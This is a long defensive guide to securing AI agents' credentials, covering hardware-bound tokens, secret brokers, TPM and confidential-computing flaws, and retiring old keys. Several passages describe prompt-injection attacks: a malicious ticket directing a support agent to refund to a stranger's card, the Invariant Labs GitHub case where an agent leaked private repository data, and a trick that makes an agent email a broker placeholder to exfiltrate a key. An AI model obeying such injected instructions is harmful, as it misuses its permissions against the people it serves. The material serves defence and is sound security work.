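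Missions are part of Hardt's answer to what he sees as a larger fault in Anthropic's guide, which is that permission to use a payments tool is too broad. He would prefer a permission that lets an agent pay one named recipient up to $3,000, once, before Friday. This would limit what a hijacked agent could do with a genuine signature. An organisation can adopt either narrow permissions or token binding without the other.

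AAuth is also at an early stage. IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026) shows that the July draft belonged to no IETF working group and that a new version followed in August. A company that accepts Hardt's criticism of bearer tokens can instead use DPoP or certificate-bound tokens, which are finished standards that already make a copied token useless on its own. AAuth is worth following for agents that need to call companies they have no prior arrangement with.

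### Which services accept bound tokens

Support for key-bound tokens is still limited among the services that agents use most. Anthropic's documentation in mid-2026 described the access token from Claude's federation as a bearer token. An organisation could therefore move every agent's key into a TPM and still send tokens to Claude that work for anyone who copies them. For those calls, the organisation has to rely on short token lifetimes and on keeping the token away from the agent's tools.

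The main protocols for connecting agents have the same weakness. Apideck's *Agent Auth* reports that MCP and A2A, a protocol through which agents call each other, still rely on bearer tokens, and that more than 150 organisations supported A2A by April 2026. If the support agent hands its token to a second agent, the second agent can do everything the token allows. The support agent can limit this by first exchanging its token for one with fewer permissions, so Apideck slightly overstates the problem when it says that bearer tokens offer no way to prevent this. But the second agent could still pass the narrower token to a third.

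Even if an agent must present a certificate or signature to get a token, a thief may still be able to use that token without the agent's key. OpenAI's exchange accepts X.509 certificates, for example, but the certificate protects the resulting token only if the token is bound to it and OpenAI checks the binding on later calls.

The shop can check any service that uses OAuth:

- **The identity provider's published settings.** `dpop_signing_alg_values_supported` indicates support for DPoP. If `tls_client_certificate_bound_access_tokens` is true, the provider can issue certificate-bound tokens.
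- **The reply to a token request.** With DPoP, the `token_type` should be `DPoP`. If it is `Bearer`, the provider hasn't bound the access token, even if the agent sent a valid proof.
- **The receiving service.** An engineer can copy a live token to another machine and make a harmless request without a proof, then try again with a proof or certificate from a different key. The service should refuse both.

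The last check is the most important, because a service that doesn't know about DPoP will probably ignore the `cnf` field and accept the token. Fett and colleagues see this as an advantage, since an organisation can start issuing bound tokens before it has upgraded every service. But a thief can still use a stolen token at any service the organisation hasn't upgraded.

Once the services an agent calls can accept DPoP-bound tokens, the shop can also register the agent with `dpop_bound_access_tokens` set to true. The identity provider must then refuse any token request from the agent without a DPoP proof, so a faulty update can't switch the agent back to bearer tokens without anyone noticing.

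## What hardware binding stops and what it does not

Hardware binding works best against a thief who copies a credential and leaves. It protects less against an intruder who stays on the agent's machine, and it doesn't stop a malicious ticket from misleading the agent.

The table compares four credentials the support agent could use. The software key is a private key stored in an ordinary file and used for months. In the last column, the TPM signs every connection or request itself, and nobody can export its key.

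| Attack | Static key | Short-lived bearer token | Token bound to a software key | Token bound to a hardware key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret found in code | Works until someone revokes it | Has usually expired | Token is useless, but a published key file works until someone revokes it | Nothing usable to find |
| Token or key copied from memory or a log | Works until someone revokes it | Works until it expires | Useless from a log, but memory may also contain the key | Useless on another machine |
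| Intruder who stays on the machine | Full use, and keeps the key afterwards | Full use, plus the last token's remaining life | Full use, and keeps the key afterwards | Full use while access lasts |
| Agent misled by prompt injection | Misuses its permissions and may leak the key | Misuses its permissions and may leak a live token | Misuses its permissions and may leak the key file | Misuses its permissions |
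| Malicious administrator | Can copy the key | Can issue new tokens | Can copy the key or register another | Can register another key |
| Physical access to the server | Can copy the key from the disk | Can copy a live token from memory | Can copy the key from the disk | Has to take the whole machine or attack the chip |

### Copies in code, logs and memory

If a developer accidentally publishes a bearer token, it will usually have expired before anyone finds it, although software that watches public code might use it within minutes. Publishing a software key is about as bad as publishing a static key, because a thief can use it to request new tokens. A thief who finds the file for a TPM key can't use it without the chip.

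A bound token found in a log is useless without the agent's key, whether that key is stored in software or hardware. An intruder who reads the agent's memory can copy a software key along with the token, but if the key is in hardware, they get only the token.

Many agents will fall between the last two columns, because they use their TPM only to obtain a ten-minute certificate for a key held in software. Anyone who copies that key can use it until the certificate expires.

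### An intruder who stays on the machine

A TPM signs for any program that has permission to use the key. If an intruder takes over the support agent's account on the server, the chip will sign the intruder's refund requests too, and the payment service will accept them.

During a break-in, an intruder can do as much harm with a hardware key as with a static key, but the hardware key limits what they can do afterwards. Suppose the intruder gets in at 2:00, an alert goes off at 5:00, and the shop shuts the server down at 5:10. If the agent used a static key or a software key, the intruder has a copy and can continue from another computer until the shop revokes it. If it used bearer tokens, they can continue until the last token expires. If it used a hardware key, they can't sign anything new after 5:10.

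With a hardware key, the intruder also has to keep coming back to the shop's server for signatures, which gives the shop more chances to notice than if the intruder had copied the key and never had to return.

However, an intruder can use those three hours to create an API key or add a user, so the shop also has to find and remove anything the agent's account created.

#### Limiting the loss

The damage depends on how long the intruder has access and how much they can do in that time. For refunds:

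**largest loss = hours of access × refunds allowed per hour × largest refund**

The Infineon SLB9672, one of the TPMs wolfSSL timed, could sign more than 300,000 requests in the 3 hours and 10 minutes of the example. But if the payment service limits the support agent to 20 refunds an hour, each no more than €50, the intruder can issue only about 63 refunds and take about €3,200.

Something outside the server has to enforce the limit, because an intruder with administrator rights can bypass a counter on the same machine. Either the payment service or a separate signing service that keeps the key in an HSM can do this.

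Anthropic counts rate limits among the controls that only make an attack tedious. An intruder who stayed just under this limit for 30 days could issue 14,400 refunds, worth up to €720,000. The limit is useful only if the shop also reduces how long an intruder has access.

#### Shortening the access

Noticing the intruder sooner probably helps most. Anthropic advises organisations to start by measuring dwell time (how long an intruder goes undetected) and to have an AI model investigate every alert before a person sees it. The shop could also leave a decoy key on the server, as Dragos did in its prompts.

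Approved-software checks help after a restart. If an intruder has changed a program covered by the machine's start-up record, a TPM key tied to that record stops working. But taking over an approved program while it is running doesn't change the record, so the check is more useful if the shop replaces its servers every day from an approved image. An intruder then has to break in again each day, and anything left on the old server, such as the React2Keys attacker's SSH key, disappears with it.

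Isolation can keep an attacker away from the key. The shop can run the model's commands in a sandbox that can't reach the TPM, and have a small program outside the sandbox request the signatures. An attacker who gets a command line in the sandbox then has to break out before using the key. The small program can also refuse to sign a refund for an order that doesn't exist. Services can further limit what the intruder can reach by accepting only named callers. In Anthropic's example, a compromised build server shouldn't be able to query production databases, even with a genuine identity.

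Revocation has to be quick, and Anthropic recommends deciding in advance who can take a service offline or replace a credential, and how fast. If the engineer on call has to wait an hour for approval, the intruder in the example can issue another 20 refunds. The shop should also check which services look up an account's status on every request. For services that don't, disabling the agent's account doesn't cancel a token it already has, so shutting down the server matters more.

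### An agent that follows a malicious ticket

Suppose a ticket contains instructions to refund an order to a stranger's card, and the model follows them. The support agent gets a signature from the TPM and sends the request. The token is current, the key matches, and the signature covers the exact amount and recipient. The identity checks all succeed because they establish who sent the request, and the support agent did send it.

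Anthropic acknowledged this limit when it announced its zero-trust guide, writing that "traditional access controls won't prevent agents from misusing legitimate permissions" (quoted in Agentic Mesh's *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents*).

Hardware binding prevents the agent from pasting its private key into a reply, even if the ticket contains instructions to do so. An agent with a static key or a key file might follow those instructions.

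#### The GitHub demonstration

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs used an agent connected to GitHub to demonstrate the problem. Its researchers put an issue, GitHub's equivalent of a ticket, containing malicious instructions in a test user's public repository. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it followed those instructions by reading the user's private repositories and putting private information in a pull request on the public one.

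The agent used the user's valid GitHub credential throughout. Keeping a key for it in a TPM would have made no difference, but narrower permissions would have:

| What the agent did | Would access to only the public repository have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Read the malicious issue | No, reading issues was its task |
| Read the private repositories | Yes |
| Opened a public pull request | No, unless the access was also read-only |

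If the agent's credential had covered only the public repository, the agent could still have posted something foolish there, but it couldn't have fetched the private information. This was a staged attack on test data, and a newer model might ignore the same instructions. But limiting the credential protects the private information whether or not the model follows them.

Agentic Mesh cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The GitHub agent had all three. If it had been able to access only the public repository, it would not have had access to private data.

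#### Harm within the agent's permissions

Narrow permissions help less when the agent needs a dangerous permission to do its work, as the support agent does with refunds. Agentic Mesh proposes that a separate service approve each action and issue a short-lived grant for it, such as permission to validate one particular invoice. Another program outside the agent checks the grant and carries out the action. If the agent delegates part of the work, the second agent gets its own, smaller grant.

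In the shop example, Lena's request could produce a grant to refund €20 for order 5512 to the card used to pay for it. A malicious ticket couldn't then change the amount or the card. This seems a sensible design for payments, although Agentic Mesh doesn't report any tests of it. The approving service must also get its facts from a source other than the agent. If it relies on the agent's summary of a ticket, whoever wrote the ticket can influence the grant.

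### A malicious administrator

An administrator of the agent's server has about the same powers as the intruder. They can copy a static key or a software key, but they can use a hardware key only through the chip.

An administrator of the identity provider can impersonate the support agent without access to the server. They can issue themselves a token in the agent's name or register their own key as the agent's. Services will accept the new key because they trust the identity provider that registered it. Keeping the agent's real key in the TPM doesn't prevent this, because neither method uses that key.

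The shop can require a second person to approve new keys and changes to trust rules, and record those changes in a log that identity administrators can't edit. For services that use static keys, the administrator of the secrets store needs the same supervision, because that person can copy every key in it.

### Flaws in TPMs

Hardware binding also depends on the TPM working correctly. CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (11 August 2026) describes two flaws, found by Intel researchers, in the reference code that many manufacturers build on. An attacker needs privileged access to the TPM to exploit either flaw, so they are mainly a danger after a break-in.

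#### Certificates for keys outside the chip

The first flaw can make a TPM attest that it holds a key that isn't inside it. An intruder could create a key in ordinary software, get the issuer to certify it as a hardware key, and copy it to another machine. The flaw affects every revision of the reference code up to the 2025 version, according to *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026) from the Trusted Computing Group, which writes the TPM standard.

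This defeats the issuer's usual challenge, which relies on the TPM to confirm that it holds the attestation key. It also prolongs the intruder's access, because the false key keeps working after the shop shuts the intruder out. The agent's real private key stays in the chip, but after a break-in on an unpatched server, the shop should still revoke every certificate the server obtained while the intruder was there.

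An issuer can protect itself before the chips are updated. The Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT10-11 Guidance* (2026) recommends a newer challenge procedure in which the issuer also compares the two names for the key in the TPM's statement. If the names are the same, the key is outside the chip and the issuer should refuse it.

#### Secrets revealed by timing

The second flaw makes a TPM's decryption time depend on the secret data. An attacker who sends many requests and times the replies can work out a message meant only for the chip, such as the issuer's challenge. That again could lead the issuer to certify a false key.

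The attack needs about one request for each bit of the message. If a TPM takes 100 milliseconds per request, recovering a 2,048-bit message would take about 205 seconds. The Trusted Computing Group therefore suggests a strict deadline for the reply. The five-minute limit in SPIRL's TPM check is too long to stop this attack by itself. Replacing RSA endorsement keys with elliptic-curve ones avoids the problem.

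#### Updates

Both flaws affect AMD's firmware TPMs. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* rates their severity at 8.5 and 8.3 out of 10, and lists fixes that AMD sent to computer makers between May and August 2026. Each maker then has to turn the fixes into updates for its own machines.

Intel is also on the CERT Coordination Center's list of affected companies. On 12 August, the list still showed AWS, Google, Microsoft, Infineon and Nuvoton as "unknown", so customers should look for newer statements from their TPM supplier.

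Installing the update once may not be enough. The Trusted Computing Group warns that some TPMs may allow older firmware to be reinstalled, and advises checking for the flaws as often as practical.

TPMs have had serious flaws before. In 2017, researchers found that some Infineon chips generated RSA keys so weak that an attacker could calculate the private key from the public one, a flaw called ROCA. In 2019, TPM-FAIL showed that an attacker could recover private keys from Intel's firmware TPM and an STMicroelectronics chip by timing their signatures. Both flaws were worse than the 2026 ones in that they let an attacker copy the genuine key. The shop should record the model and firmware version of each TPM, and be able to replace all its agents' keys quickly.

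### Attacks on confidential computing

A confidential virtual machine encrypts its memory to keep the cloud provider out. Since 2025, researchers have broken this protection several times with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module:

| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | Affected products | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX | Reads encrypted data on its way to memory |
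| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | About $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Redirects memory addresses |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Reads encrypted data on its way to memory |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Discards data on its way to memory |

SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP are the chip makers' names for their protected environments. DDR5 is the newer kind of memory. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) attributes WireTap to Georgia Tech and Purdue, and Battering RAM to KU Leuven and Birmingham.

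#### How the memory attacks work

WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail all exploit memory encryption that, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, always produces the same encrypted value for the same data at the same address. Battering RAM does this by making several addresses lead to the same place in memory. In WireTap and TEE.fail, the attacker watches the memory and learns which encrypted values correspond to which data, without breaking the encryption.

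Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used this to extract an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign false reports about any machine. They also presented another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own and ran AI workloads that looked protected but weren't. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) adds that the attack takes about three minutes but also requires control of the operating system's kernel.

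DDRop works because the processor doesn't check that the data it reads from memory is current. When the interposer discards a write, the processor later reads the old data and decrypts it without an error. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues used this on Intel TDX in *DDRop* (2026) to make a malicious virtual machine report the measurements of a trusted one. The attacker needs control of the server's software and one brief visit to install the interposer. Active attacks had previously worked only on DDR4, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

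A false attestation report could be as bad as a stolen key, because a key service that releases secrets only to attested environments might send the agent's secret to the attacker's machine.

#### The makers' replies

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) classes the three 2025 attacks as out of scope because they need physical access. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix, and AMD took the same position on Battering RAM. But AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a different physical attack that AMD also considered out of scope.

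A software update probably can't solve the main problem. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel says it can't use one to change the memory encryption on current processors.

#### Attacks that need no visit

Several attacks published in 2026 require only control of the host's software, a threat that confidential computing is supposed to withstand. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, which let a malicious host read and change protected memory on AMD servers with a 100% success rate. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. The title suggests that a machine with that flaw might be able to pass for an updated one.

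Two more attacks became public in November, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). Mior can read and change a virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation. It worked in all 1,000 attempts on one EPYC processor, but the attacker must control both the server's start-up firmware and its hypervisor. Skyfall requires control of only the hypervisor, and researchers used it to recover a disk-encryption key from a test machine. AMD treats both attacks as real flaws. It lists fixes dated 12 August for both, and planned to send server makers further firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior.

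Even a genuine attestation report may not show which machine is at the other end of a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of tying a report to an encrypted connection. None stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine, because the report describes the software, not the server's location.

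### A rented server and a machine in the office

On an ordinary rented virtual machine, the interposer attacks add little risk. The provider can already read the agent's memory, and outsiders would have to get into a guarded data centre. The August TPM flaws matter more because an intruder with administrator rights could exploit them over the network. The shop should ask its provider whether the virtual TPMs have the fixes.

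An organisation that rents confidential virtual machines because it doesn't trust the provider should deal with the software attacks first, since a compromised host can carry them out without anyone opening the server. Its key service should refuse machines whose reports show firmware older than the fixes. Interposers matter if the organisation also fears the provider's technicians, tampering during delivery or a government order, which De Meulemeester and colleagues list as ways to get access. Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to particular processors known to be in secure locations.

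In an office, a burglar is a more realistic threat than a researcher with an interposer. A burglar who takes only the disk can copy a static key or a software key, unless the disk is encrypted. Any bearer token on the disk will soon expire, and a TPM key won't work without its chip. A burglar who takes the whole computer has the chip too, and may be able to start the agent and let it log in. A start-up PIN would prevent that, but then the agent couldn't restart unattended at night.

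The shop should therefore lock the machine away and disable its identity as soon as anyone notices it is missing. It should also install the TPM updates on the machine, because the flaws affect the AMD and Intel processors in many office computers. The shop can ignore TEE.fail, DDRop and the other attacks on memory encryption unless the machine runs confidential workloads.

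## Handling services that accept only a key or password

The online shop can put an agent's private key in a chip, but its database will still ask for a password and its courier for an API key. For services like these, the shop has three options, in order of preference:

1. A temporary account that a secrets manager creates on demand and later deletes.
2. A broker that keeps the secret and adds it to the agent's requests.
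3. A stored key with narrow permissions, a fixed source address and an expiry date.

### Temporary database accounts

A secrets manager stores secrets and releases them to approved programs. Some can also create database accounts, so that no agent needs a lasting password. For the stock agent, it would work like this:

1. The agent presents its certificate or its Kubernetes token to the secrets manager.
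2. The manager checks what `stock-agent` may do in the database.
3. The manager logs in to the database with its own account and creates a new one with a random password.
4. The agent receives the password and connects.
5. When the task ends or an hour has passed, the manager closes the agent's connections and deletes the account.

In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, step 3 could take two commands:

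```sql
CREATE ROLE "stock-agent-4c1f" LOGIN PASSWORD '...'
  VALID UNTIL '2026-12-05 15:00';
GRANT SELECT ON stock TO "stock-agent-4c1f";
```

The database still accepts only passwords, but each agent's password expires, and the account name identifies the agent in the log. Seven agents with one-hour accounts would use 168 accounts a day, so the manager has to delete old accounts reliably.

PostgreSQL checks the expiry time only at login, so a connection that is already open continues past three o'clock. The manager therefore has to close connections in step 5.

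The manager's own password is the only lasting one left. The shop should let that account create users and grant only the permissions the agents need, and have the manager change the password after setup so that no employee knows it.

The agent also sees its temporary password, so a malicious ticket could still expose it. IDSA, an industry group, describes a stronger version in which a gateway puts the temporary credential directly into the database session, so the agent never receives it. This combines the first two options and is probably the best choice for the shop's database, if the shop can find a gateway that supports it.

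### A brokered call step by step

The courier gives the shop one API key and has no way to create temporary accounts, so the shop needs a broker. Suppose the support agent wants a return label for order 5512:

1. The agent's code sends an ordinary web request to the courier's address, with a placeholder where the key would go. The sandbox sends the request to the broker.
2. The agent proves its identity to the broker, for example with its certificate.
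3. The broker checks whether the support agent may call this address, with this method and path.
4. The broker fetches the real key, replaces the placeholder, and sends the request over its own encrypted connection to the courier.
5. The broker returns the label to the agent.
6. The broker logs the agent's name, the destination, the decision and the time, but leaves out the key.

The check in step 3 can also cover the body of the request. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that compares the body with an approved structure. Such a broker could let the support agent create return labels but refuse any request with extra fields.

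The broker has to read encrypted web traffic to replace the placeholder, so the agent's software must trust a certificate authority that the broker controls. Some programs ignore the proxy settings or accept only certain certificates. With Varlock's *Credential proxy*, an open-source broker for developers' machines, such a program bypasses the broker and sends the placeholder, so the call fails without exposing the secret.

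### Claude Tag's Agent Proxy

Anthropic runs a broker called Agent Proxy for Claude Tag, its agent for Slack. Each Slack thread has its own sandbox, and all requests leaving it go through Agent Proxy except GitHub traffic, which has a separate proxy. According to Anthropic, the credentials are in a separate store, and an administrator can't view a credential after saving it there.

Agent Proxy checks which credentials apply to the channel and adds the matching one after the request has left the sandbox. It handles several kinds of connection:

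| Connection | Long-lived secret in Anthropic's store | What Agent Proxy sends |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API key | The key | The request with the key added |
| AWS access key | The access key | The request, signed again with the real key |
| AWS role or Google Cloud identity | None | A request that uses a short-lived cloud credential |
| Customer's own gateway | None | A signed token that identifies the agent |

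For the AWS access key, the software in the sandbox signs with placeholder values. Anthropic explains that Agent Proxy replaces that signature with a new one. For the last two rows, Anthropic issues a ten-minute token that identifies the customer's organisation and the channel's agent. A cloud platform exchanges the token for its own credential, while a gateway checks the token directly. Anthropic says neither the model nor the sandbox receives the token or the resulting credential.

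Agent Proxy carries only HTTP and HTTPS, so it can't connect an agent to a database that uses its own protocol. The shop could instead put a small web service in front of the database. If that service offers only order lookup, it also prevents the agent from running any other query.

#### What the allowed hosts limit

An administrator has to list the hosts that may receive each stored key. Anthropic's *Give Claude access to your tools* says the list can't consist of `*` alone, and that an administrator can also restrict a key by path and method, for example to allow reading but not deleting. These settings control which functions Claude can call but not which records the service returns, so the account behind the key needs narrow permissions too.

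Host names are a weaker limit than they seem on a large cloud, where customers may share them. Anthropic warns that if an administrator allows `storage.googleapis.com`, which every Google Cloud customer uses, Claude can reach storage in any project that grants its identity access, including projects outside the organisation. An attacker could give the shop's agent access to a storage folder, then use a malicious ticket to make it copy the shop's files there. Google's Principal Access Boundary policies can prevent this for the permissions they cover. On AWS, the shop can allow only the host name of its own storage folder, or restrict the role to resources in its own organisation.

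#### The block on new credentials

For Google Cloud connections, Agent Proxy enforces Claude Tag's default block on requests that would create new credentials or reveal existing ones. It refuses all requests to some services, including Secret Manager and Cloud Build. For other services, it checks the function name and refuses, for example, functions whose names start with `generate` and end with `Token`.

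The block relies on a list of names, which can miss something, and Anthropic's *Limits for federated cloud access* calls it "best effort" and no substitute for narrow permissions. If an agent needs Cloud Build, the administrator also has to turn the block off for that whole connection. The shop should still leave it on where it can.

#### After disconnection

When an administrator removes a Google Cloud identity, Claude stops using it within about a minute. Anthropic says a credential Google has already issued stays valid until it expires, though only Agent Proxy holds it. An AWS session lasts an hour, so one that began just before the removal could stay valid for almost an hour afterward.

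This matters little if the shop is just retiring a channel. If the shop suspects someone has broken into the broker, it should also remove the identity's permissions in Google Cloud, because Google checks those permissions when it receives a request.

#### The log

Claude Tag can export a record of network requests, but Anthropic warns that the record can omit requests that went through. An investigator should therefore compare the export with the log of the service that Claude called.

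### Tests of two brokers

Published tests of brokers are small. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a broker that their company, Corvic AI, sells. Code in the sandbox made a successful GitHub call without having the GitHub credential. The researchers then looked for the credential in environment variables and files, and sent requests to services that repeat back whatever they receive. They didn't find it, and all 16 checks had the expected result.

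A connection to a second service failed because the broker's configuration put the key in a header, while the service reads it from the URL. Nothing leaked, but the shop should test each connection before deleting the old key.

Kenney and colleagues also gave each of eight threats a score out of 25 before and after adding the broker. The score for finding a credential in the running program fell from 20 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own estimates. The smaller drop makes sense because a broker that holds a key with full access will use it for any request that passes its checks.

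Jin and colleagues tried to get agents to reveal an API key. Agents that held the key revealed it every time, while agents that used the CapSeal broker never did. A second test, of whether agents would use a credential on a forbidden host or path, was less informative because even the agents without CapSeal never did so. The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request on the researchers' local setup, so speed is unlikely to be a reason to avoid using a broker.

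### A stored key with limits

Sometimes neither of the first two options works, perhaps because a supplier's program insists on reading the key from its own settings file. The shop then has to store a key where the agent can read it, and limit what a thief could do with it:

| Limit | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Use of functions the agent doesn't need | Misuse of the functions it does need |
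| Source address | Use from a thief's own computer | Use from the agent's machine or network |
| Expiry date | Use of old copies | Use before that date |

Each agent should have its own account at the service. If a service has no accounts for software, Anthropic suggests paying for a separate user seat and creating the key under that seat.

These limits are also worth setting on keys held in a broker, although limiting a key by source address protects it less if the broker has many customers. Pluto Security reports that Claude Tag's requests come from a shared range of addresses. If the shop limits its courier key to that range, a thief can't use the key from an address outside it, but might be able to add the key to their own Claude Tag account and call the courier through that account.

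The courier's key needs to last only until the contract ends on 31 March. If the courier lets customers set an expiry date, the shop should now set the key to expire that day.

### How a broker can fail

#### A permitted host returns the secret

A broker controls where a secret goes, but the service that receives it might send it back. An error page or debugging function may repeat the whole request, including the key, which puts the key in the agent's input.

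Varlock searches uncompressed text replies of up to 2 MB for the secret and replaces it with the placeholder. It doesn't check compressed replies, which the agent can request, and it misses a key that the service has re-encoded or cut short. Varlock therefore advises against sending a secret to any host that might return it. The experiment by Kenney and colleagues doesn't show how common such leaks are, because its echo services weren't on the broker's list and never received the credential.

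An attacker can also use a permitted service to obtain the secret. Suppose the agent is allowed to send email through an outside service. A malicious ticket tricks the agent into writing the placeholder in the body of a message, the broker replaces the placeholder with the real key, and the email service delivers the key to the attacker. Varlock's *Proxy routing rules* describes this attack, and by default Varlock replaces placeholders only in request headers. In fnox, a similar tool, each rule allows the placeholder in one part of the request, and fnox refuses any request that contains it elsewhere.

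The shop should do the same and block any courier path that echoes requests back. It can test this with a fake key before storing the real one.

#### The broker can't tell agents apart

If all twelve of the shop's agents reach the broker with the same password, the shop has recreated a shared account. Zuplo, which sells API gateways, proposes a setup with this weakness, in which Claude Tag stores one Zuplo key and the gateway adds the real keys for Stripe and other services. This is easy to manage, but the gateway can't distinguish between the channels that use the connection, and anyone who steals the Zuplo key can use all the services behind the gateway.

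There are several ways to separate agents:

- **One broker for each agent.** *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare system that runs a small broker beside each agent. An intruder in the agent's container can send requests through that broker, but can't read its keys.
- **Identification by the operating system.** CapSeal asks the operating system which process is calling, as SPIRE's helper does.
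- **A credential for each agent.** Infisical, which makes a secrets manager, gives the agent and the broker separate identities and keeps rechecking what the agent may do. The documented setup logs in with a client ID and a client secret, however, so the shop would need to protect another static secret. A certificate or platform token is better.

The broker and the agent also shouldn't run as the same user on the same machine without a sandbox. Varlock says an agent in that setup could start a process outside the broker's view and fetch the secrets from their original source.

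Even if the broker can tell the agents apart, the courier sees only the shop's key. To trace a parcel to an agent, the shop has to match the courier's log with its own, which is easier if the broker adds the same request number to both.

#### One store holds every key

A broker removes copies of keys from agents and laptops but collects the keys in one place. The React2Keys attacker used one credential to take every secret in a secrets manager, and the breach at OpenCode may have exposed keys that many customers had stored there.

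The broker proves its identity to the secret store with a private key in its TPM, so a thief with a copy of the broker's disk can't open the store from another machine. The TPM can't protect the courier's API key in the same way, because the broker has to send that key to the courier. An intruder who controls the running broker can read each key as the broker uses it.

Where a service accepts public keys, as SSH servers do, the chip can hold the actual login key and sign with it. For everything else, the shop can reduce what an intruder would find:

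- Run separate brokers for payments and for less sensitive work.
- Let each broker fetch only the secrets its own agents need, and only when it needs them.
- Set an alert for a broker that requests many different secrets in a short time.

Jin and colleagues also suggest running the broker in a confidential computing environment, which would help against someone who controls the rest of the server. Their prototype doesn't include that hardware protection.

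### Should an agent hold a key at all?

People have used Anthropic's test of whether a control makes an attack impossible or merely tedious to support opposite designs. IDSA uses it to argue that an agent should hold no credentials, so that there is nothing on it to steal. Kenney and colleagues also want to keep reusable secrets out of the agent's reach, because a model can't be relied on to keep a secret. For high-security deployments, Anthropic suggests using a proxy outside the agent's environment to add the key to the agent's requests.

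Hardt wants every agent to sign its requests with its own private key, as in his AAuth protocol. Each service could then verify for itself which agent called. With a broker, the courier can tell only that the caller had the shop's key, and the shop has to trust the broker's log to show which agent it was. Signing also doesn't require a store of secrets that work for anyone who copies them.

The broker works with services as they are now, whereas the courier would have to change its systems to accept Hardt's signatures. The courier has no obvious reason to do that for one customer.

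IDSA's claim that there is "nothing to steal" is true only of the agent. The broker still holds the courier's key, and a thief who copies it from the broker can use it anywhere. By Anthropic's strict test, the broker makes it impossible to steal the key from the agent but only harder to steal it from the broker.

Some of the disagreement is about what "agent" means. Hardt's design needs a key that belongs to the agent, but the model and the commands it runs don't need access to that key, because a separate program can do the signing. The broker also needs some way to recognise each agent, and a private key is one of the best.

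### Combining the two designs

Cloudflare gives agents short-lived tokens bound to a key held by the harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls.

*Agent Authenticator*, a design from November 2026, uses a separate program to keep a different hardware key for each agent and each service. The harness sends the program the identity of the service the agent has actually connected to, so a misled model can't request a signature for one site and use it at another. A person uses a passkey to approve the agent's permissions in advance, and approves high-risk actions individually. For services that accept only older credentials, the program can use a broker, and it records those calls with a lower security rating.

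Nobody has built the full system yet. It also relies on software to check which program requests a signature, and someone with administrator rights could defeat that check.

The shop can build a simpler version from existing parts. It puts each agent's key in a signing program outside the sandbox, and uses it differently for each service:

| Service | What the agent's key does | What the service receives |
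|---|---|---|
| Payment service | Signs the request | A token bound to the agent's key, with proof |
| Courier | Identifies the agent to the broker | The shop's API key |
| Database | Identifies the agent to the database gateway | A temporary account's password |

Like any inspecting proxy, the broker must pass requests with certificate-bound tokens to the payment service without decrypting them. Once the courier accepts signatures, the shop can remove its API key from the broker without giving the agent a new identity.

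Claude Tag's gateway connection already uses part of this design. Anthropic signs a token that names the agent, and it says the customer's gateway checks this token before forwarding the request with the customer's own credentials. The gateway can therefore apply different rules to each agent, even if the system behind it accepts only one password. But Claude reuses each token for about five minutes, so the gateway can't limit each token to one use, and anyone who copied one could use it until it expired.

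## Switching a running deployment and checking that the old credentials are dead

Setting up a new way to log in doesn't turn off the old one. The support agent may have its own identity and a working federation rule but still call Claude with the shared API key. Even if the agent has stopped using the key, a thief who copied it in March can keep using it. The shop hasn't finished the switch until every service rejects the old secret.

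### The procedure for one credential

1. Set up the new method beside the old one, without changing the running agent.
2. Check which credential the agent is really using.
3. Remove the old secret from one agent, then from everywhere else.
4. Watch the service's records for remaining use.
5. Disable the old secret.
6. Wait until even the rarest jobs have run.
7. Delete it.
8. Set a policy that forbids new ones.

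Anthropic lets API keys and federation work side by side, so the shop can move one agent at a time. Anthropic's published migration has fewer steps than the list above: configuring federation in parallel, checking which credential is used, unsetting the key everywhere, and revoking it.

The additional steps are there because the key may have users nobody knows about. An administrator can quickly re-enable a disabled key but can't restore a deleted one. According to Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026), Google similarly tells customers with Gemini keys to disable the old key once the new one works, and to delete it only when the new one is fully live.

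### The leftover key that overrides federation

Step 2 matters because an agent can have two credentials and give no sign of which one it uses. Anthropic's software library looks for a credential in five places, in this order:

1. Credentials that the agent's own code passes to the library
2. The environment variables `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` and `ANTHROPIC_AUTH_TOKEN`
3. A saved profile that `ANTHROPIC_PROFILE` selects
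4. The environment variables for federation
5. The active saved profile, if there is one

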